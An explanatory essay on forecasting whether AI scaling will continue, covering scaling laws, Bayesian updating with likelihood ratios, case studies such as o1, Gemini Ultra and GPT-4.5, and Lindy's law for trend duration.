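# Weighing the arguments for and against continued AI scaling: how to forecast from uncertain evidence

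## What exactly is being forecast

AI scaling means improving artificial intelligence systems by training them with more computation and more data. It has driven much of the field's progress since about 2019. That year, AI systems could finish only software tasks that take a human expert a few seconds (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). By late 2026, the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." by the testing organisation METR (November 2026).

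Meta announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion, in the expectation that AI scaling will continue. Researchers disagree about whether it will and where it leads, and writers often present this as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did in a 2023 dialogue. But the question "will scaling continue?" is too vague to assign a probability to. Two people can agree on every fact about the next five years and still answer it differently if one takes it to be about spending and the other about results.

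### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶, an increase of more than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about three years.

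Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer, but subtler work, such as writing a novel, is harder to reward.

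Inference is running a finished model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers, so its operator can often get a better answer by letting it run longer.

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same performance with less compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses invented round numbers to illustrate this. He supposes that an idea acts as a twofold "compute multiplier", so that a coding score that used to cost $10 million in training now costs $5 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate the yearly gain at between twofold and sixfold, a wide range for something that compounds.

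These quantities are easy to confuse when someone quotes a growth rate. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) combine hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year per dollar with spending that grows 2.5-fold a year, which roughly matches the fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs. They then multiply by a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms to get about elevenfold, which they round down to ten and call growth in "effective compute". The same industry can therefore be described as growing fourfold a year in training compute or tenfold in effective compute. Over five years, the two rates produce totals that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

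### The scaling law

The believers' confidence began with a regularity in pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The term with N is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on finite data. These two terms shrink as power laws as N and D grow. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

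A developer can use the formula to find the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, which implied that the field's largest models were too big and had been trained on too little text. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. It holds only for minimising training loss on a fixed compute budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and developers often depart from it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

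The constants first published were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the curve. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed version made matters worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Putting models with 20 tokens per parameter into the formula gives these predictions, each row using a hundred times the compute of the row above:

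| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Returns diminish fast in absolute terms. The last hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than a fifth as much as the first. The returns are also very regular, because each hundredfold increase removes about 56 percent of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.817, and halving that remainder takes roughly fifty times the compute at any point on the curve. A loss of 2.530 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 12.5 equally likely tokens. At 1.878 the number is about 6.5, and at the floor it is about 6.2.

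Sceptics can therefore cite this table as evidence that improvements are shrinking towards zero, while believers can cite it as evidence of a law that needs no revision as budgets grow. Neither can tell from the table how much ability a 0.077 drop in loss adds, because the formula predicts only loss.

The lower rows are also less reliable than their three decimals suggest. The largest models used in the fit had around 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations. With the original constants, the bottom row would be about 1.79 instead of 1.88, a difference larger than the entire improvement from the final step. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew as compute increased beyond that of the runs used to fit it.

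### Three claims under one word

The inputs claim is that compute, data, money and research effort will keep growing fast until a stated date. The returns claim is that further inputs will keep producing improvement at roughly the past rate. The sufficiency claim is that this improvement will lead, without a fundamentally new method, to systems that can do most human cognitive work.

An electricity grid planner who has seen the connection requests and construction contracts for new data centres might accept the inputs claim until 2030. But those documents don't show what a model trained there will be able to do, and she may reasonably expect little. Genewein and colleagues call compute growth the tractable half of the forecasting problem and its conversion into capability the hard half. If each equal step in ability needs a tenfold increase in effective compute, even tenfold yearly growth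 yields only steady, linear progress. Bengio and colleagues take four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. In one, gains from the present approach hit fundamental limits. The historical parallel given for this scenario is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, accepts the returns claim but rejects the sufficiency claim. In a November 2025 interview he declared the "age of scaling" over, which many people took as a prediction of a stall. He then clarified that scaling will keep delivering improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). A forecaster who thinks he predicted a stall would wrongly count each stronger model as evidence against him.

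Conversely, an investor might accept that a training run a hundred times larger would produce a much better model but doubt that anyone will pay for it. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, and they note that companies may cut back sharply if revenue doesn't follow. That investor accepts the returns claim, but only as a conditional about runs that may never take place. Evidence about one claim should therefore not be counted as evidence about the others; a cancelled data centre, for example, bears on inputs but hardly at all on whether the method works.

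### RAND's division of the field

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, look for the cruxes of the debate, the questions whose answers change the forecast. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They consider it arguably the central crux whether scaling existing architectures will be enough to reach AGI.

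One answer is "continuation and sufficiency". Its supporters point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for the laws to fail at any particular scale. They expect synthetic data to make up for a shortage of human text, and they take the breadth of what models already do as a sign that the models are learning something general. The opposing answer, "plateau and insufficiency", includes researchers who think a few targeted innovations will close the gap, as well as critics such as Yann LeCun, who thinks current language models lack world models and the ability to plan. The most pessimistic supporters of this answer think current systems cannot even invent the architecture that would succeed them.

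Sarma and colleagues say that the crux contains two questions, whether the trajectory continues and whether it points at the right destination, but each of their labeled positions answers both at once. No label fits Sutskever's view that the trajectory will continue but won't be sufficient. Their account of what evidence would settle the matter does separate the two questions. They expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and they discount further gains on loss and benchmarks because both sides predict those. They would watch performance on unfamiliar problems, causal inference and long tasks with many steps.

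They also sort forecasters into three types. Scaling maximalists, among whom they count Amodei, expect larger training runs and AI-assisted research to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning will lead to AGI but needs significant work beyond scaling, and they give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. This group includes LeCun and, at its more sceptical end, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Economic skeptics doubt that AGI, once built, would transform the economy quickly, because of regulation, the slowness of organisations and the need for robots and factories.

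An economic skeptic can accept all three claims about scaling. Slow productivity growth would confirm the skeptic's view without affecting the technical argument, so measures of economic output are poor tests of the claims. The line between maximalists and paradigm shift advocates is less clear. Sarma and colleagues allow the maximalists "incremental algorithmic improvements" and list "new training paradigms" among the innovations that the other camp is waiting for. Classifying an advance as one or the other takes judgment, and one from September 2024 fits either description.

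### The case of the reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) show accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute and of thinking time. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

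Amodei sees the episode as a continuation of earlier scaling. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, when he wrote it down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a few things: compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal for a reward. He said of reinforcement learning (RL), "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training."

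Sutskever described the same events to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), as a transition from one type of scaling to another, but added, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." He argued that pretraining gave companies a recipe that reliably improved with size, whereas now they have to ask whether a given use of compute is the most productive one. He conceded that the word "scaling" becomes ambiguous when a company adopts a completely different way of training.

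The technical record does not settle which reading is right. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. That counts against anyone who had forecast that larger pretraining runs would supply the gains. But it also means that the underlying network was still of the old kind, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* points out that o1 still drew on a fixed body of pretraining data. In January 2025 Amodei used both readings in the same passage, classing reasoning models as "shifting the paradigm" and describing such shifts as a new type of scaling added to the process.

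Suppose that in January 2024 one person predicted that scaling would keep delivering large gains, and another predicted that scaling was running out and that further large gains would need a new training method. If "scaling" means larger pretraining runs, o1 counts against the first forecast and vindicates the second. If it means putting more compute and data into neural networks with whatever training objective works, the same facts about o1 support the opposite conclusion.

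Both sides can abuse the freedom to choose a definition. A believer may count every new technique that uses a lot of compute as scaling, and since nearly all of them do, no event could then count against the hypothesis. A sceptic may call each improvement in technique the missing breakthrough. It therefore matters when a definition was written. A hypothesis predicted what happened in 2024 if it named reinforcement learning in 2017, but not if someone added reinforcement learning afterwards. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* considers and rejects the suspicion that Amodei rewrote his view in hindsight.

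Sutskever's interview suggests a more principled test. He said that anything value functions achieve, by estimating partway through a task how well it is going, can be achieved without them, only more slowly. Such a technique counts as algorithmic progress because it saves compute, whereas a new method would produce results that the old recipe could not reach with any affordable amount of compute. Nobody can apply this test to o1 with confidence, because nobody has run the expensive experiment of scaling up pretraining alone until the model solves three quarters of the AIME problems or the budget runs out.

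So the boundary has to be a convention, fixed beforehand. The most useful convention defines the scaling paradigm broadly, as training neural networks of roughly the present kind with more compute and data, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This matches what developers now do and spend money on, and it counts o1 as a continuation of the paradigm. However, pretraining loss followed a published formula across many orders of magnitude, while reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law, as Patel said to Amodei. Someone who believes in scaling and adopts the broad definition therefore can't be as confident as the evidence on pretraining allowed them to be under the narrow one.

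### Three propositions that can turn out false

The inputs claim is that by 31 December 2030 the research group Epoch AI, whose data Bengio and colleagues use, will have published a central estimate of at least 10²⁹ operations for training a single model, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning together. This would be a thousandfold rise from 10²⁶ in 2025, or about fourfold a year, which is the average Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade. The threshold is demanding. Bengio and colleagues calculate that the recent fivefold yearly growth would bring a 3,000-fold increase by 2030, but the growth they cite as possible without hard limits in energy, chips or data is only 125-fold.

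This report tests the returns claim using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The claim is that by 31 December 2028 METR will have reported a horizon of at least 320 hours, or eight working weeks, for a publicly available model. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, that requires a doubling about every seven months, the pace that Sarma and colleagues report for 2019 to 2025. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR (November 2026) reports, a model would reach 320 hours around the end of 2027. The forecast is void unless the largest training run grows at least tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, by Epoch AI's estimates, because if spending stalled too, a stall in ability would not be evidence about returns. It is also void if METR stops measuring time horizons, which is a real possibility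 with tasks this long.

Sufficiency is the hardest to define. The proposition is that by 31 December 2035 an independent, blind-graded comparison will have shown an AI system doing at least as well as paid professionals on more than half of a random sample of projects. The sample must cover the full range of occupations done at a computer and include projects of up to a month's work. If nobody has run such a comparison by then, the proposition counts as false, because a company with such a system would have strong reason to commission one. The deadline is close to that of a forecast by Amodei, who in early 2026 put a 90 percent probability on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Many paradigm shift advocates expect to wait longer.

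The system must also get its abilities mainly from pretraining and reinforcement learning, though it may also use any amount of reasoning, tool use and synthetic data. The proposition is false, however capable the system is, if its core is something like the architecture LeCun proposes, which learns abstract representations of the world and does not predict tokens. It is still false if today's kind of AI invents that architecture, although many scaling maximalists would count that as a win.

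## How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

When a new model, chart or news story appears, a forecaster must decide how much to change the probability assigned to each of these propositions. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. An argument is strong when it draws attention to an observation with a ratio far from 1.

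Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new probability. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 50 percent is 1 to 1 and 80 percent is 4 to 1:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives the returns claim even odds and then sees a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, which is 75 percent. A ratio of one third would have made them 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The starting point matters as well:

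| Probability beforehand | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% | 98% |

Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio for a one-off event such as the release of a model. A forecaster has to estimate how likely the event would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Two careful people may arrive at ratios of 2 and 4, but both are far below the 16 needed to move a forecast from 20 percent to 80 percent.

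### Believer and Skeptic

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), published in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, is the standard statement of both sides. In it, two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, argue about whether developers will run out of data, whether scaling has worked so far, and whether models understand the world. Skeptic first claims that the data falls short by five orders of magnitude. Believer finds it more remarkable that such a simple method got as far as GPT-4, and points out that benchmark scores have improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Skeptic answers that the benchmarks reward memorisation and that models fail at long tasks.

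Patel then gives his own view instead of speaking through his characters. He sees a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with algorithmic progress and better hardware, will lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that Skeptic is right that language models and anything like them will fail.

Odds of 70 to 30 are about 2.3 to 1. For someone who began at even odds, all the arguments in the dialogue together would count for less than one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Patel doesn't say where he began or how far each argument moved him, so a reader can't tell which ones mattered most. His two outcomes also omit some possibilities, such as scaling reaching AGI in 2045, or a collapse in investment stopping it before anyone learned whether the method was sound. His 70 percent requires some version of the inputs, returns and sufficiency claims all to hold, so he must give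 each of them at least 70 percent.

### Evidence that both sides expected

A very surprising result can still have a likelihood ratio of 1. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening whether or not a claim is true, seeing it is no reason to believe the claim more or less.

The best evidence for continued scaling comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code. It did this by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate. This is strong evidence that loss keeps falling as the curve predicts, because the prediction would probably have missed if the trend had been about to change.

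But the curve holding so far is hardly evidence for the sufficiency claim. Skeptic grants that models already beat humans at predicting the next token and asks whether that leads to general ability. Someone who thinks it doesn't would also have expected models to predict tokens this well. Believer and Skeptic could watch the curve hold for another eight orders of magnitude and still disagree about sufficiency as much as they do now.

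### Predictions and explanations after the event

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a fact supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have the same theory and the same data supporting it, but the second person is far more credible. The first person could have recited the results however the coin landed, while someone guessing in advance would get all 99 right by luck only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts.

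John Maynard Keynes objected that the date of a prediction adds no support by itself. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the extra support. Colin Howson gives an example that favours Keynes's view. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30 percent are black and concludes that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. This conclusion is well supported even though it comes entirely from the data. According to *State of the field*, even philosophers who favour prediction now mostly agree that a fact used in building a theory gives it some support.

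An explanation given after the event is weaker because its author was free to choose a different one. Suppose a theory treated ten outcomes as equally likely, and after the seventh occurs, its defender adds details that make that outcome look inevitable. The forecaster should still use one tenth as the probability of that outcome under the theory. A prediction made in advance removes this freedom and lets other people check that its author didn't have it.

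Patel uses this reasoning against the sceptics. He writes that someone can explain GPT-4's performance by calling the model a vast lookup table that will never generalise, but "that's a story that none of the skeptics pre-registered." He adds that believers such as Sutskever and Amodei had more or less described the coming progress as early as 12 years before.

The claim about the sceptics is too strong, as two papers published before GPT-4 show. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, considered a model that manipulates linguistic form well enough to pass tests meant to require understanding. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task with enough training data, without the system learning to generalise, and he published a test designed to expose this.

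A weaker version of Patel's point still holds. Neither work predicted how well a model of GPT-4's size would do, so both were compatible with much worse results. Some critics did make definite predictions and were wrong. In a footnote to *Will scaling work?*, Believer mentions that the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out failures of common sense in ChatGPT that GPT-4 corrected a month later. That is strong evidence against the theory that such failures are permanent, but much weaker evidence against the theory that models will keep making them on harder questions.

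The believers' record should also count for less, because many people made bold forecasts about AI in the early 2010s, and a list drawn up in 2023 will naturally feature those who turned out to be right. Allowing for all this, a ratio of perhaps 2 in favour of the returns claim seems fair for GPT-4's performance, with a lower ratio for the sufficiency claim.

### Gemini Ultra: a ceiling or a slow competitor?

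Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Months earlier, the analysts Dylan Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, had put Gemini at five times GPT-4 in their headline. Skeptic cites an estimate of almost five times the compute and asks why the scores are nearly the same. These are some of the results in Google's *Gemini* (2023):

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
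| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects, with 32 sampled chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 87.8% | 95.3% |

If pretraining had reached a ceiling near GPT-4's level, scores like these were what one should expect. Call their probability 0.8.

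If there was no ceiling, the scores need another explanation, and several were available at the time. Believer's is that Google hadn't caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. He offers it after the fact, but it is plausible, since Google was releasing its first model of this class nine months after OpenAI. A fivefold increase is also fairly small. Believer puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at a hundredfold, and fivefold is only about a third of that in orders of magnitude. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, it would remove about a quarter of the loss above the floor.

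The tests also measured the models poorly. Human experts score 89.8 percent on MMLU, so neither model had much room left below expert level. Google also found that a hundred extra training steps on website extracts related to HellaSwag raised Ultra's score on that test to 96.0 percent, above the 92.3 percent it measured for GPT-4 when tested the same way. A difference of a few points could therefore reflect what a company happened to include in its training text.

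Together, these explanations might have made the probability of similar scores without a ceiling 0.4. The observation would then have been twice as probable if the returns claim was false. Someone who gave that claim an 80 percent probability should have lowered their odds from 4:1 to 2:1, or about 67 percent.

Two months later Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that it matched Ultra's quality with less compute. This shows that Google had used Ultra's compute inefficiently, as Believer supposed. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, since a more efficient developer would reach the same ceiling with less compute. Later models that clearly exceeded GPT-4 were stronger evidence against one.

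The estimated compute gap has also shrunk from fivefold to 2.4-fold. Epoch AI now estimates about 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations for Ultra and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A smaller gap would make the similar scores less surprising, but this argument is partly circular. Epoch AI inferred Ultra's compute partly from its test scores, so a model that scores like GPT-4 will tend to get an estimate close to GPT-4's. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

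A forecaster who moved from 80 to 67 percent in December 2023 reasoned well, even though the move was in the wrong direction. Similar scores are fairly common without a ceiling, so the forecaster was unlucky. One who fell to 20 percent reasoned badly, because that change needs a ratio of 16 and therefore a probability of only 0.05 for similar scores without a ceiling. Believer, who didn't change his forecast at all, also made a mistake, although later events supported his view.

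### The plateau reports of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger training runs were disappointing their developers. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the main stories. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not be better at coding. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous sources at Anthropic thought Opus performed worse than it should have, given its size and cost.

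In the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) reported Sutskever's statement that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His statement is stronger evidence because he had been a leading advocate of the approach, but weaker because he was running a new company built on an alternative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". A chief executive would say this whether or not a wall existed, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

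Outsiders could not tell from the stories what had gone wrong. The loss might have stopped following the formula, or it might have fallen as predicted without improving the abilities people care about. Those abilities might also have improved, but too little to justify the price. A result is disappointing relative to an expectation, and outsiders knew neither the expectation nor how much compute Orion had used.

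The reports were some evidence against the narrow claim that larger pretraining runs were still improving models at the old rate. Suppose such stories had a probability of 0.6 if improvement had slowed and 0.2 if it hadn't, since hardware failures, power shortages and inflated hopes can also make employees unhappy. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 1 against the claim, so someone who gave it a probability of 80 percent should lower that to 57 percent.

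The reports should have moved forecasts much less on the broader returns claim, which also covers reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier, and Hu and Tong describe its technique as the industry's response to the problem. Gloomy stories about the first route are nearly as likely if progress continues by a second route as if it stops. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the claim seems generous, and it lowers the same believer's confidence from 80 to 73 percent.

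Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) noticed that OpenAI's technical paper called it "not a frontier model" and that the company deleted the line within hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
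| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The employees had described the product accurately. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and a far smaller reasoning model beat it on three of these four tests. But GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling had stopped producing gains.

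*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* examined whether GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than the trend implied. It fitted a curve of test scores against compute for eight Llama 3 models, all released within eight months, and extended it. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, its scores fell on or above the curve. Improvements in the later stages of training also raised those scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, but correcting for fourfold yearly gains in efficiency gave similar results. The public had little reason to be impressed, because a tenfold increase in compute is only half as large, in orders of magnitude, as GPT-4's hundredfold increase, and OpenAI had released several better models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

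Developers then shifted spending to later stages of training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from those later stages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning whose gains stayed proportional to the logarithm of the effort over long runs. The time horizons METR measures also kept lengthening.

It was correct to conclude from the reports that larger pretraining runs had become poor value for money. But inferring that AI progress was about to stall was an avoidable mistake, because evidence for a second route to progress was already public.

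### What laboratories keep to themselves

Most of the relevant evidence is published late or never. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute and data from its report on the model, citing competition and safety. The report also describes successful predictions, but OpenAI chose which ones to include. OpenAI says it registered forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before training ended, but it published them together with the results, and readers can't know which other forecasts it made. It did disclose that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group of problems, which makes the rest more believable.

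A friend at one of the laboratories told Patel that nothing worth reading gets published any more, and Patel assumed that the unpublished results would shorten his timelines if he knew them. A lack of publications has a likelihood ratio like any other observation, and it favours fast progress if laboratories hide their successes more than their failures. A company has a reason to hide a discovery that would help its competitors, but it has just as good a reason to hide a failed training run when it is raising money.

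In 2024, OpenAI's secrecy hid both good news and bad news. Believer suggests in the dialogue that one laboratory might already have got models to improve by training on their own output, and that researchers were confident for reasons they couldn't disclose. Nine months later OpenAI announced o1, and optimism about the secret work looked justified. But OpenAI was also keeping quiet about Orion that year, and an outsider who took its silence about pretraining for good news would have been wrong until the leaks in November.

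Patel's inference is therefore sound when there are specific signs of a hidden success and revealing it would hurt the developer. The inference weakens with time, because these companies sell products and a method that works should appear in one within a year or two. If it doesn't, continued hints about secret progress become evidence that there was little to hide.

A forecaster also can't give a probability and expect unseen evidence, on average, to raise it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the laboratories' files would raise her probability to 80 percent, and a 40 percent chance that they would lower it to 55 percent. The weighted average is 70 percent, so that must be her forecast now. Patel's 70 percent stands if he had already allowed for what he couldn't see, but otherwise he should have given a higher number.

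### Saying in advance what would count against a view

Karl Popper admired theories that evidence could prove wrong and distrusted those that can explain any outcome. Both of Patel's characters can explain away evidence against their views. Believer can attribute any weak model to a developer that is behind on algorithms, and Skeptic can say that any test a model passes only measures memorisation.

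Skeptic takes the bigger risk of being proved wrong. He names SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faults in real software, as a true measure of the ability to solve problems over a long stretch of work. At the time, GPT-4 scored 1.7 percent and Claude 2 scored 4.8 percent. Fourteen months later, o3-mini scored 61 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked and somewhat easier selection of the same kind of problem. Skeptic chose the test in advance, so he can't fairly dismiss it now, and a ratio of 3 or more against his position seems reasonable. Believer admits he would be embarrassed if a model with a hundred million times GPT-4's scale were only slightly better than GPT-4, but nobody will be able to test that for a very long time.

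A useful commitment specifies an event, a date and a probability under each view. At one doubling every seven months, METR's time horizon would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 100 hours by the end of 2027. Suppose people who accept the returns claim give that a probability of 90 percent, and people who reject it give it 30 percent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an undecided observer moves from 50 to 75 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.7, or one seventh, and the observer falls to 12.5 percent. The observer moves further after a miss because people who accept the claim were so confident that the event would happen.

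## What to assume when nobody understands why the trend holds

To use Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs a starting probability to update, and for AI trends that is hard to estimate. No accepted theory explains why loss falls so regularly as compute grows, or why the time horizons METR measures keep doubling, so nobody can calculate when either trend will stop.

Sceptics often say that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period. A sigmoid starts out that way and then flattens, forming an S shape. The total number of cases in an epidemic follows a sigmoid because the disease runs out of people to infect, and any physical process must eventually run out of something. The slogan is therefore true, but it would be just as true if AI progress levelled off next spring or in 2060, so its likelihood ratio for any claim about the date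 is close to 1.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this complaint in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) about people who use the slogan to dismiss forecasts of very capable AI. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it, just as an epidemiologist can predict the end of an outbreak if she knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible. For anyone who lacks that understanding, he proposes Lindy's law, which says that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. He dates the scaling era from 2019, seven years ago, so he expects it to last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 percent.

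### Gott's argument

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen, and the law takes its name from an anecdote about predicting how long a comedian's career would last. The formula behind Alexander's 22 percent comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who worked it out on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment in its history.

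Suppose a trend will last T years in total and is now a years old. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives another t years if T is greater than a + t, or in other words if a/T is less than a/(a + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 falls below a/(a + t) with exactly that probability, so

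chance of surviving a further t years = a / (a + t)

A trend that has held for seven years has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of holding for two more, which leaves Alexander's 22 percent chance that it ends in that time. The chance that a trend lasts as long again as it already has is one half, which is Lindy's law. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) recounts that Gott predicted the Berlin Wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

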